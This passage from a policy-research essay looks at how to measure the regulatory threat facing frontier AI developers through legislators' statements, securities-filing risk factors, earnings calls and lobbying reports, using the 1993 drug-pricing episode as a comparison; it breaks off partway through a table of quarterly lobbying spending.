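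The largest entry in a stage-weighted index for that week would have been Illinois's SB 315, which was waiting for the governor's signature and would not require an audit until 2028. The federal news was about preemption, and Axios had reported on the White House's negotiations only four days before the Commerce Department acted. From that record, a careful outsider would have concluded that the federal government was reducing the threat to frontier developers. But the department's order left Anthropic without the use of its best models for 19 days. Since then, any developer about to release a more capable model has had reason to allow for another such order, and a count of bills won't show how much developers allow for that risk.

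## What legislators said

Legislators can put pressure on a company without a bill. In *Legislative Threats* (2006), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck uses ten case studies from different areas of law to explain how. A legislator demands that companies change a practice and warns that she will otherwise pass a law they would dislike, implying that she will drop the law if they comply. If they do, she has changed their conduct without winning a majority, surviving a veto or defending a statute in court. Halfteck thinks this does more harm than good in the long run because it bypasses the normal limits on making law.

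A threat that works this way often leaves no bill behind, so a researcher has to go back to the statements themselves.

### General calls, conditional threats and commitments

Many statements about AI are general calls for rules, without naming a company or bill. At a House subcommittee roundtable in 2026, Representative Dave Min said he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not start thinking seriously about AI, according to an article republished by his office. A conditional threat adds a demand and a penalty, such as "publish your test results by spring or we will legislate". A commitment ties the speaker to a particular text. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made one in June 2026 when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes the draft, which is nearly 270 pages long and covers the governance of frontier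 models.

These statements give companies different reasons to act. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, and a safeguard that legislators want would cost it $5 million. The chances below are illustrative.

| Statement | Chance of a law if the company refuses | Chance if it adopts the safeguard | Expected saving from adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General call | 12% | 11% | $1 million |
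| Conditional threat | 25% | 10% | $15 million |
| Commitment to a named bill | 40% | 37% | $3 million |

The commitment to pass a named bill poses the largest threat, but only the conditional threat gives a company reason to adopt the safeguard to forestall a law. A company that expects the bill to pass whatever it does has more reason to prepare for the law or try to shape it. Some very firm statements have the same effect. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Senator Richard Blumenthal said in September 2023, in remarks published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the only question was "how soon and what". His remarks offer companies nothing in return for good behaviour, though they do give them a reason to try to influence the "what".

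### Turning statements into data

Political scientists have already compiled large datasets of legislators' statements. *Politics of Feelings* (2026) analyses 1,766,113 congressional floor speeches from 1973 to 2024. It excludes duplicates, speeches of fewer than ten words, and purely procedural remarks, which a language model identified. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) classifies about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by purpose and partisanship. *C-QUERI* (2025) separates the dialogue in hearings into questions and answers.

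To measure threat, a researcher would also have to record each statement's target, its demand, any penalty it mentions and whether it names a bill. In July 2024, for example, five senators wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, asking among other things whether the company would let government agencies test its next model before release. The target was OpenAI and the demand was early access, but the letter stated no penalty, so researchers could disagree about whether it was a threat.

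A second person should therefore code the same statements independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when threats are rare. Suppose two coders each label 20 of the same 200 statements conditional threats, and they agree on 180 of the 200. That is 90% agreement, but they agreed on only 10 of the 30 statements that at least one of them called a threat. They would agree on 82% of all statements by chance, because both label most statements as something else. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

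*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the style of congressional press releases changed quickly between 2021 and 2025, with a rise in em-dashes that may reflect machine-assisted writing. The study didn't measure the number of releases, but if drafting now takes less effort, an office can issue more warnings without being any more determined to legislate. Counting distinct demands is therefore safer than counting releases.

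### Counting mentions of AI

The simplest measure is how often legislators mention AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) searched legislative proceedings in 80 countries for "artificial intelligence" and found 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The United States had 240 of the 2023 mentions, behind the United Kingdom with 405. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), covers 75 countries and reports 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21%. Comparing its 2024 count with the earlier edition's 2023 count would wrongly show a 13% fall.

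A mention can also mean very little. When *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI in the US Congress, it counted each event once, however many speakers raised the subject, so a long debate and a passing remark had equal weight. It found 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 reports by Congress's research service that mentioned AI in 2019 and 2020, so half of the total came from researchers rather than legislators. Of the 48 mentions in committee reports in 2023, 16 came from the two appropriations committees, which decide how to spend money, and a developer might see those as a sales opportunity rather than a threat.

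### How members of Congress talk about AI

Two reviews of individual members' statements give a better idea of what they want. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur gathered public statements and bills in 2026 and found enough to classify 256 members. Among them, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in either party took the opposite view.

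Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Staff for Democrats she had called critical protested that their bosses' views were more nuanced, and she moved a dozen to other categories. One of them was Min, who had warned of a revolution but then sent her a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". A second coder would not have caught this, because both coders would have read the same warning. A company's lobbyists can ask a member's staff in private, so they may know that a speech overstates what the member would vote for.

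*What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to search for statements by every member of Congress and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members. About 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) seriously. But seven of the 21 the post names were mainly or only worried about losing a race to China, a concern that can lead a legislator to want fewer rules. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy.

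Legislators can also change what they ask for while talking about AI as much as ever. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports that members began 2023 discussing a new federal agency for AI and ended it discussing rules for particular sectors and harms. The group represents technology companies, which mostly prefer such rules to a new agency, so someone independent should check its finding. If it is right, the likely cost to frontier developers of the rules under discussion fell in 2023, while mentions of AI rose sharply.

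### Credibility: a hearing and a veto

Halfteck suggests that a threat is more credible if the legislator has committed herself in advance, has a reputation for following through, or is angry enough to act regardless of the consequences. For AI, credibility also depends on whether she can get a bill to a vote and whether the other party would support it.

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, at which Altman testified, had considerable support from both parties. The official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists 13 senators present, four of them Republicans. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called for restrictions on AI systems and, in some cases, bans, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, discussed creating a national regulator. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was less definite.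 He asked whether Congress would balance innovation against its responsibility to the country, and hoped the hearing would bring an answer closer, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

Nobody at the May 2023 hearing had committed to a text or a deadline, and Blumenthal, as a subcommittee chair, couldn't schedule a vote of the full Senate. Fortune (2023) reported that day that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* records him telling another hearing in July that "the urgency here demands action". In September he and Hawley announced a joint legislative framework, which was more specific than a speech and harder to disown. No licensing law followed, though, and Blumenthal lost the chair when Republicans took control of the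 Senate in 2025. A developer would have had reason to take him more seriously in September 2023 than in May, and much less seriously two years later.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his veto message left open the possibility of new regulation. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature on a solution that could include new law. Newsom had the power to sign such a law, and opponents could quote his formal promise back at him. He signed SB 53 a year later.

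Newsom's veto message was a better guide to whether a law would come than to what it would contain. He objected that the vetoed bill applied only to developers of the largest models, but SB 53 has the same limit. A company could have inferred from the veto that another bill had a fair chance of becoming law and still misjudged which companies it would cover.

Even a proposal's sponsors can change their minds about what it should do. NOTUS reports that the bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 combined national safety guidelines with limits on states' power to regulate AI developers. By December Trahan, one of its sponsors, was backing a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. She still supported federal legislation, but the revised bill lacked the relief from state law that had made the June draft attractive to developers.

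### Drug prices in 1993

The best evidence that companies respond to a political threat that never becomes law comes from the pharmaceutical industry. Early in 1993 President Clinton put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force on health care reform, and that spring leaks suggested it would control drug prices. The plan he presented in September contained no such controls, and Congress abandoned it a year later. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied what drug companies did in the meantime.

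Every company faced the same political climate, so a change in average prices could have had many other causes. Ellison and Wolfram therefore compared companies by how much they stood to lose. One measure was the average time left on a company's patents, since longer-lived patents meant more future profit to protect. The other was the share of its sales from drugs used mainly by the elderly, because the government could readily influence those prices through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

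In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes in the data on top-selling drugs were increases of about 4.2%. The industry's trade association had asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a common limit on price rises. The department refused on 1 October, but many companies had evidently settled on the same figure anyway. Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to use it, although the result is only weakly significant. A year earlier, these same companies had been less likely to keep to a comparable range, so the result is harder to attribute to their usual pricing habits.

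Patent life did not predict which companies used the 4.2% figure, but it did predict which ones increased their political contributions, with a correlation of 0.80. Much of that correlation comes from Amgen, which had the longest patents and raised its contributions almost fivefold. Without Amgen, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.49. Companies under the same pressure may therefore respond in different ways, and a study that looks at only one kind of response can miss some of them.

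The restraint was also much clearer in list prices, which anyone could look up, than in the prices that buyers of antibiotics paid. AI developers might likewise respond to political talk more readily by publishing a safety framework than by changing how they test models. In their earlier working paper, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, Ellison and Wolfram found that the companies with the longest patents and growing political contributions held prices down more than others in 1992 and 1994. They found little difference in 1993, perhaps because most companies had pledged restraint by then. Comparing AI developers could fail in the same way if they all adopt safeguards when the pressure is greatest.

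### Is talk too cheap to measure?

Legislators can call for regulation as easily as they can hold a hearing, and some say openly that they doubt Congress will act. At the roundtable where Min spoke, Representative Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not have faith in the institution. Experienced lobbyists know this, so a well-advised company can be expected to ignore most of what legislators say.

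The usual reply is that companies may react to talk even if it never leads to a law. Ellison and Wolfram describe an earlier study of the oil price shock of the late 1970s. It found that large American oil companies held down the price of home heating oil, relative to the oil they sold to power companies, when television news covered the subject heavily. But Ellison and Wolfram point out that the coverage may itself have been a response to prices.

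The drug case only partly supports this reply. The president backed health care reform, his party controlled both chambers, and drug companies' shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market during the year the plan took shape. Investors clearly took the threat seriously. The companies were responding to a credible threat, even though the plan later failed, and not to a speech that nobody expected to matter.

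For AI, comparing speakers could separate the two explanations. If developers adopt safeguards as readily after speeches by legislators with no say over the agenda as after speeches by committee chairs and governors, they are probably reacting to bad publicity. If they respond mainly to people who can bring a bill to a vote or sign it, the prospect of law is the more likely reason.

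## Regulation warnings in securities filings

Securities filings come from the companies themselves, whereas bills and speeches are evidence about legislators and leave researchers to guess what companies made of them. Every US public company files an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a Form S-1. Both forms include risk factors, passages that warn investors about what could harm the company.

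The risk factors in a company's securities filings include dated statements about how regulation could hurt it. These statements are an imperfect measure of the regulatory threat the company perceived, because lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company in court and include many risks that nobody at the company expects.

### What the law requires

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, where "material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, which is nearly the p × C in the definition of threat. But the company doesn't publish either number, so a reader learns only that its lawyers thought the risk might matter. The sentence "new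 laws could harm our business" could describe a remote chance of a huge loss or a high chance of a modest one.

A company's size also affects whether it needs to warn investors about a law. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. A law that cost it $100 million would take about 0.03% of that, too little to need a warning on financial grounds alone. The same law might worry a smaller developer a great deal.

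A company's lawyers usually draft the risk factors with an outside law firm. They start from last year's text and often look at what competitors have written. Executives, directors and auditors review the draft, and the banks selling the shares also review it if it is for an S-1. The policy staff who follow a bill may contribute a sentence or two.

Everyone involved in a filing has a reason to add warnings and very little reason to remove them. Investors who lose money can sue over a missing warning, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary one. A 1995 law also shields companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if meaningful warnings accompanied the forecasts. Suppose omitting a risk would cost a company $20 million in court if the risk came true, and adding a sentence about it costs $10,000 in lawyers' time. The sentence is worth adding if the risk has more than a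 1 in 2,000 chance of coming true. The presence of a warning is therefore almost no evidence that the risk is likely.

The incentive is even stronger for an S-1 because the 1995 protection does not cover initial public offerings, and a company can be liable for a material omission from its S-1 even if the omission was an honest mistake. The SEC has tried to limit the padding by requiring companies, since 2020, to put generic risks under a separate heading and to add a summary if the risk section runs past 15 pages.

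The verb tense of a warning is more informative than the warning itself. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing security risks as hypothetical when, they alleged, it already knew of a flaw in its Google+ social network. Careful lawyers now separate what "may" happen from what "has" happened. Almost any company can write that regulators may act, but a statement that they already have is good evidence that they did.

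### Thirty thousand annual reports

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI in these filings. The researchers searched more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The search produced over 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not estimate how many relevant sentences the search missed.

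The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the rise after 2022. The share that mentioned it in the section describing their business grew much less, from 12% to nearly 25%.

Most of this growth cannot be about threats to AI developers. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business, which is about three-fifths of the companies that warned about AI. Warnings rose sharply in banking, real estate, pharmaceuticals and electric services. The researchers quote, for example, a sentence from the energy technology company Baker Hughes about hackers who use AI. The 43% includes electricity companies that fear such hackers as well as developers that fear a licensing law.

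The SEC may also have pushed the numbers up. Its chair repeatedly warned companies about misleading claims on AI, and its staff asked for more company-specific disclosures. Earlier studies reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it. Mentions of AI risk could have risen for the same reason even if no legislature had considered an AI law.

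Two of the researchers labelled 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies by type of risk. The sample included the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI only as a risk, for the first time that year. Legal risks were the most common type. The ten technology companies averaged 17 sentences each on legal risks, 11 on competition, 8 on harms to society and 2 on reputation, with some sentences counted under more than one label. The two researchers agreed well on which sentences were legal (Cohen's kappa was 0.80) and less well on which concerned competition (0.60).

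The "legal" category covers compliance costs and uncertain rules, but also copyright claims and liability for harm. A developer facing a dozen copyright suits would therefore score high on legal risk even if it expected no new laws.

The sample contained nothing on dangerous capabilities, the subject of most safety frameworks. Yet Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all in the sample directly or through a parent company, had signed the Seoul commitments on such capabilities in May 2024. They may have left these severe risks out of their filings because they thought them immaterial to investors or were wary of admitting to them. A search of annual reports for 2024 would therefore have been a poor guide to why these companies had safety frameworks.

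Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found vague, standard wording in all three groups, although they did not measure how much there was. For example, Meta wrote that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", which would have been true in any year and under any government.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Alphabet warned investors about AI well before anyone proposed a general law on it. In August 2018, Microsoft wrote that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that controversial uses could damage its brand. In February 2019, Alphabet wrote that AI products could "raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", and neither company named an AI law in these passages.

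By July 2023, Microsoft was warning of liability under "new proposed legislation" on AI in places such as the European Union. Alphabet's January 2024 report listed very similar harms, including regulatory action and liability under new and proposed laws. A few days later, Meta told investors that US agencies were reviewing AI and that other countries were considering general legal frameworks for it. By early 2025, the EU's AI Act was in force, and Alphabet and Meta both named it in their filings.

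Over these years the passages first discussed ethics, then unnamed legislation, then a specific statute. A count of sentences about AI would miss that change. To measure it, a researcher can match each sentence in a company's new report to the closest one in the previous report, set aside the near-identical ones, and read the rest.

Suppose a company's filing had 12 sentences on AI risk last year and has 20 this year, a rise of 67%. Matching sentences between the two filings shows that the company kept nine of the old sentences, dropped three and wrote 11 new ones. Six of the new sentences concern competition and copyright, three mention possible regulation in general terms, and two name a bill. Only the last five are relevant to regulatory threat, and the two that name a bill are far stronger evidence of it than the other three.

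Evidence from other subjects supports looking at additions and specificity. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that made large changes to the wording of their reports later had lower share returns than companies that changed little. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity by the share of words that name particular people, places, organisations, dates or amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors.

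For AI regulation, a simple scale would do:

| Score | What the sentence contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An AI risk with no reference to rules | Flawed algorithms |
| 1 | Rules in general | New and proposed legislation |
| 2 | A named bill, law or agency | The EU's AI Act |
| 3 | A named rule or action, and its effect on this company | An export order that forced a company to withdraw a model |

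High specificity scores tend to come late, because a company has the strongest legal reason to name a law once it has passed. By then p is 1 and only the cost is uncertain. A company trying to forestall or shape the AI Act would have been most active earlier, when the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The measure also needs a sample limited to developers, because other companies can be just as specific. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, quote an infrastructure investment fund, run by the asset manager Blackstone, that names the AI Act and its possible penalties.

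Annual reports are too infrequent to track a bill. SB 1047 was introduced and vetoed between consecutive annual reports at both Alphabet and Meta. Companies must update their risk factors each quarter if there is a material change, but a bill that might cost Alphabet 0.03% of its revenue would be unlikely to qualify.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers most important to the history of safety frameworks, were private companies when most safeguards began, so they had no duty to publish a 10-K. Both published their first safety frameworks in late 2023, but neither has a public filing from 2023, 2024 or 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, but their reports describe risks to their own businesses.

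Both companies began to go public in 2026. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. OpenAI did the same a week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By late October, OpenAI's offering was expected in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). There was no sign of a public S-1 from OpenAI by early December.

The confidential drafts could be more useful than the final versions. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish every earlier draft along with its S-1, at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic's first draft dates from 11 days before the Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026. Comparing that draft with the October version would show how much one government action changed what the company wrote about regulation. The company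 has also kept revising the public version, and Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) collects reports of an amendment on 2 November with new financial results. Researchers can therefore date Anthropic's warnings over a few months of 2026 much more precisely than any annual report allows.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk factors take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. The section's length does not measure regulatory threat, since the next longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with no frontier AI models to regulate.

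In the passage that drew most attention, Anthropic warned that its engagement with policymakers and its public positions on AI could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic did not name President Trump or his administration, but Axios wrote that "the subtext is clear", as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

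The word "disproportionate" is important because a licensing law that applied to every frontier developer would be costly but not disproportionate. Anthropic was describing a government that might use its existing powers against one company because of that company's opinions. That risk belongs in a measure of government pressure, but it differs from the expected cost of a future law and may have the opposite effect on safeguards.

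Other parts of the S-1 do concern rules for the whole industry. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes several of them. Anthropic told investors that it had advocated regulation of frontier AI, that such rules would apply to Anthropic itself, and that they could raise its compliance costs or slow its releases. It added that policymakers might not adopt the approaches it supports. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model's release in some extreme cases. A company that helps write a law it expects to raise its own costs is plausibly engaged in shaping, as defined earlier, though it may also simply think the law is needed.

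The warnings differ in whether the event has already happened and in what safeguards would do about it:

| Warning | Already happened? | Likely effect of more safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| New industry-wide rules on frontier AI | In some states and the EU | Could forestall, shape or prepare for them |
| Stricter demands based on Anthropic's own disclosures | Yes | More openness could make it worse |
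| Selective enforcement because of its public positions | It alleges retaliation in court | A stronger public stance on safety could make it worse |
| Renewed export controls on its models | Yes, in June 2026 | Unclear |

In its warning about disclosures, Anthropic wrote that regulators had used what it disclosed as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors faced. In this case, a safeguard raises the regulatory threat instead of lowering it, much as Maxwell argued happens to firms that do a lot voluntarily.

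The dispute with the Pentagon is similar. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding the government's actions retaliatory, and that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. In this case, Anthropic's restriction on its own product led to the government pressure. A researcher who counted references to government action in the S-1 and compared them with safeguards could find that the two rose together and wrongly conclude that the pressure had produced the safeguards.

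The passage on export controls scores highest on the scale above. As Zhou (2026) summarises it in *The China Clause*, Anthropic recounted the restrictions of June 2026 and warned that similar orders might recur, last longer or cover more models. By contrast, a warning that strict rules in Western countries could help competitors in less regulated regions would fit almost any technology company. The S-1 gives no probability for any of these events.

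Readers disagree about how much weight to give the text. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies often caution investors about changes in regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks some parts still deserve attention. He also argues that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and the sacrifices it would make for safety, to look like a normal company. If he is right, the S-1 overstates some risks and understates others, since lawyers add unlikely risks while executives soften the ones that might frighten investors. Lansing suspects that publicity is another motive for being open about danger.

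### SpaceX's warnings

SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, is the other developer with a recent S-1. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, considers the filing one of the most significant looks yet at the legal issues of running a frontier AI platform. According to MLex (2026), SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as particular risks for xAI. It also singled out the "Spicy Mode" of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which could produce explicit or exploitative images.

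SpaceX warned about things xAI's product had done and laws that had already passed. A draft reported in April described allegations that people had used its AI to make sexual images without consent, including some that depicted children. The possible consequences included losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). The Star adds that listing an outcome does not necessarily mean the company expects it.

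The two filings may differ partly because they were published five months apart. SpaceX published its S-1 in May 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, the day the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models. SpaceX could hardly have warned investors in May about an order that surprised everyone in June. The filings may also reflect a real difference, with Anthropic fearing a hostile administration and SpaceX fearing ordinary regulators. It would be fairer to compare SpaceX's next annual report with Anthropic's first, provided both companies' lawyers knew about the same events when they wrote them.

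SpaceX's filing also has to cover rockets and satellites, and in June an investor group complained to the SEC that the company had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The absence of a warning about regulation, like the presence of one, is therefore weak evidence of whether a company saw a threat.

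### Exposure to particular agencies

Armstrong, Glaeser and Hoopes (2023) show in *Measuring Corporate Regulation* that risk factors contain more than caution. They searched 10-Ks for the names of federal agencies used together with words such as "audit" or "compliance". Because agencies have standard names and acronyms, the search makes few mistakes. It produces a yearly score for each company's exposure to each agency, and these scores can be combined into one for regulation overall.

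The measure passes some basic checks. Drug companies score high on exposure to the Food and Drug Administration, and scores rose overall after Congress tightened accounting rules in 2002. A more demanding check used SEC investigations that were secret until freedom of information requests later revealed them. Companies with higher SEC exposure scores were more likely to be under investigation, even after allowing for permanent differences between companies and for conditions in their industry that year. Managers usually know about an investigation because the agency has contacted them, so the filings evidently reflected some of their private knowledge.

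The scores were also related to profits and share prices. Among companies in the same industry and year, overall exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with a pre-tax return on assets 1.8 percentage points lower. When Trump unexpectedly won in 2016 after promising to cut regulation, the shares of highly regulated companies gained more than those of others.

Lasting differences between companies accounted for 66.9% of the variation in overall exposure, and changes that affected all companies in the same year accounted for only 4.7%. Another 16.5% came from changes over time that were specific to individual companies. A gap between Alphabet's score and Microsoft's therefore probably reflects their different businesses, or their lawyers' habits, more than a difference in how they view upcoming legislation. Comparing a company's score with its own score from the previous year is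 more useful.

A version for AI could count references to the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission near words for AI models. It would capture the kind of executive action that a count of bills missed in June 2026. But it would miss most of what developers had to think about between 2023 and 2025, because the original measure covers only federal agencies, while SB 1047 came from a state legislature and the AI Act from the European Union. The original measure is also better at detecting attention from regulators that already have power over a company than fear of a law that does not exist yet.

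### Earnings calls

Public companies also hold a quarterly conference call with investors to discuss their results. Executives give prepared remarks, then take questions from analysts. Their answers are less scripted than a 10-K, and because the calls are quarterly, they can show more precisely than an annual report when a company's concerns changed. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each held two calls between the introduction of SB 1047 and its veto.

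Hassan, Hollander, van Lent and Tahoun (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, turned such calls into a measure. They first compared political texts, including a textbook on American politics, with non-political ones to find pairs of words typical of political discussion. For each call they then computed

political risk = (weighted number of political word pairs within 10 words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym) / (number of word pairs in the call)

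A pair gets more weight the more common it is in political texts. Dividing by the length of the call prevents a long call from scoring high merely because it is long.

Companies with higher scores had more volatile share prices, invested and hired less, and later donated and lobbied more, as expected if the measure captured real concern. The researchers also read samples of the transcripts to check that high-scoring passages were about political risk. Around 90% of the variation in scores was specific to individual companies rather than shared across an industry or the whole economy, which suggests the measure could help distinguish one developer's worries from another's.

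But political risk is much broader than regulation. Armstrong and colleagues judged only three of the measure's 120 most important political topics to be regulatory: the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Reserve. The others include "public opinion" and "the Taliban". Average political risk peaks around elections and crises, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' own measure of exposure to regulators climbs steadily. A company could therefore score high on one measure and low on the other even if both are accurate.

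The method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could replace the political textbook with AI bills and committee reports, and the non-political texts with announcements of AI products, so that the resulting word pairs would be typical of AI law and not just of AI. Scoring the prepared remarks and the answers separately, and recording who raised the subject, would also help. If executives bring up an AI bill unprompted in a call meant mainly to reassure investors, they probably have a reason. If an analyst asks and the executive deflects, the call shows what investors were worried about but not much about the company.

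Many earnings calls would not mention regulation, and it would be hard to tell why. The company might have seen no threat, or nobody might have asked, since analysts have mostly wanted to know how much the big technology companies are spending on data centres and when the spending will pay off. OpenAI and Anthropic, being private, held no such public calls in the years when they introduced their safety frameworks.

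## Lobbying and political spending

OpenAI and Anthropic published no securities filings before 2026, but their federal lobbying reports go back almost to their first safety frameworks. OpenAI's reports begin in the last quarter of 2023 and Anthropic's in the first quarter of 2024. Lobbying costs money, while adding a warning to a securities filing costs almost nothing, so a company that pays lobbyists presumably cares what the government does. But the amount it spends doesn't show what it wants the government to do, which is a serious problem here because the two companies have sometimes lobbied on opposite sides.

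### What companies have to report

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists files a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The company reports its lobbying spending as a single total, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, as OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 shows. It also lists the issues it lobbied on, its lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to divide the total between issues or disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill.

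The Act leaves out a good deal of political work. It defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once and whose lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for a client. A former senator who advises a company on strategy but never contacts anyone in government doesn't have to register. Testimony to Congress and advertisements aimed at the public don't count either. Reports usually omit lobbying of state governments too, although companies may choose an accounting method based on tax law that includes it. Anthropic (2026) used the Act's definitions for its first-quarter report, so its total excludes any work on state bills.

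Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in early 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. The coalition's filing doesn't show which members wanted the extra lobbying.

A company's own lobbying reports are the safer basis for tracking its spending over time. Outside lobbying firms also report what each client paid them, but the company's total is supposed to include those fees, so adding the two risks double counting. Legis1, a legislative data service, reaches $4.94 million for Anthropic since March 2023 by adding $1.02 million from outside firms to the $3.92 million the company reported. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending in the last quarter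 of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company reported $840,000.

### Spending since 2023

The table below uses those reports. Most of the figures for OpenAI come from Ithildin and most of those for Anthropic come from Legilist, two sites that compile filings. OpenAI's total for early 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, and both companies' totals for the second quarter come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

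| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Events in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $260,000 | Outside firms only | Biden's executive order on AI |
| Q1 2024 | $340,000 | $100,000 | SB 1047 introduced |
| Q2 2024 | $480,000 | $150,000 | California Senate passes SB 1047 |
| Q3 2024 | $430,000 | $220,000 | SB 1047 reaches the governor, who vetoes it |
| Q4 2024 | $510,000 | $250,000 | Trump wins the presidency |
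| Q1 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | $920,000 | House passes a moratorium on state AI laws |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | Senate rejects the moratorium; SB 53 signed |
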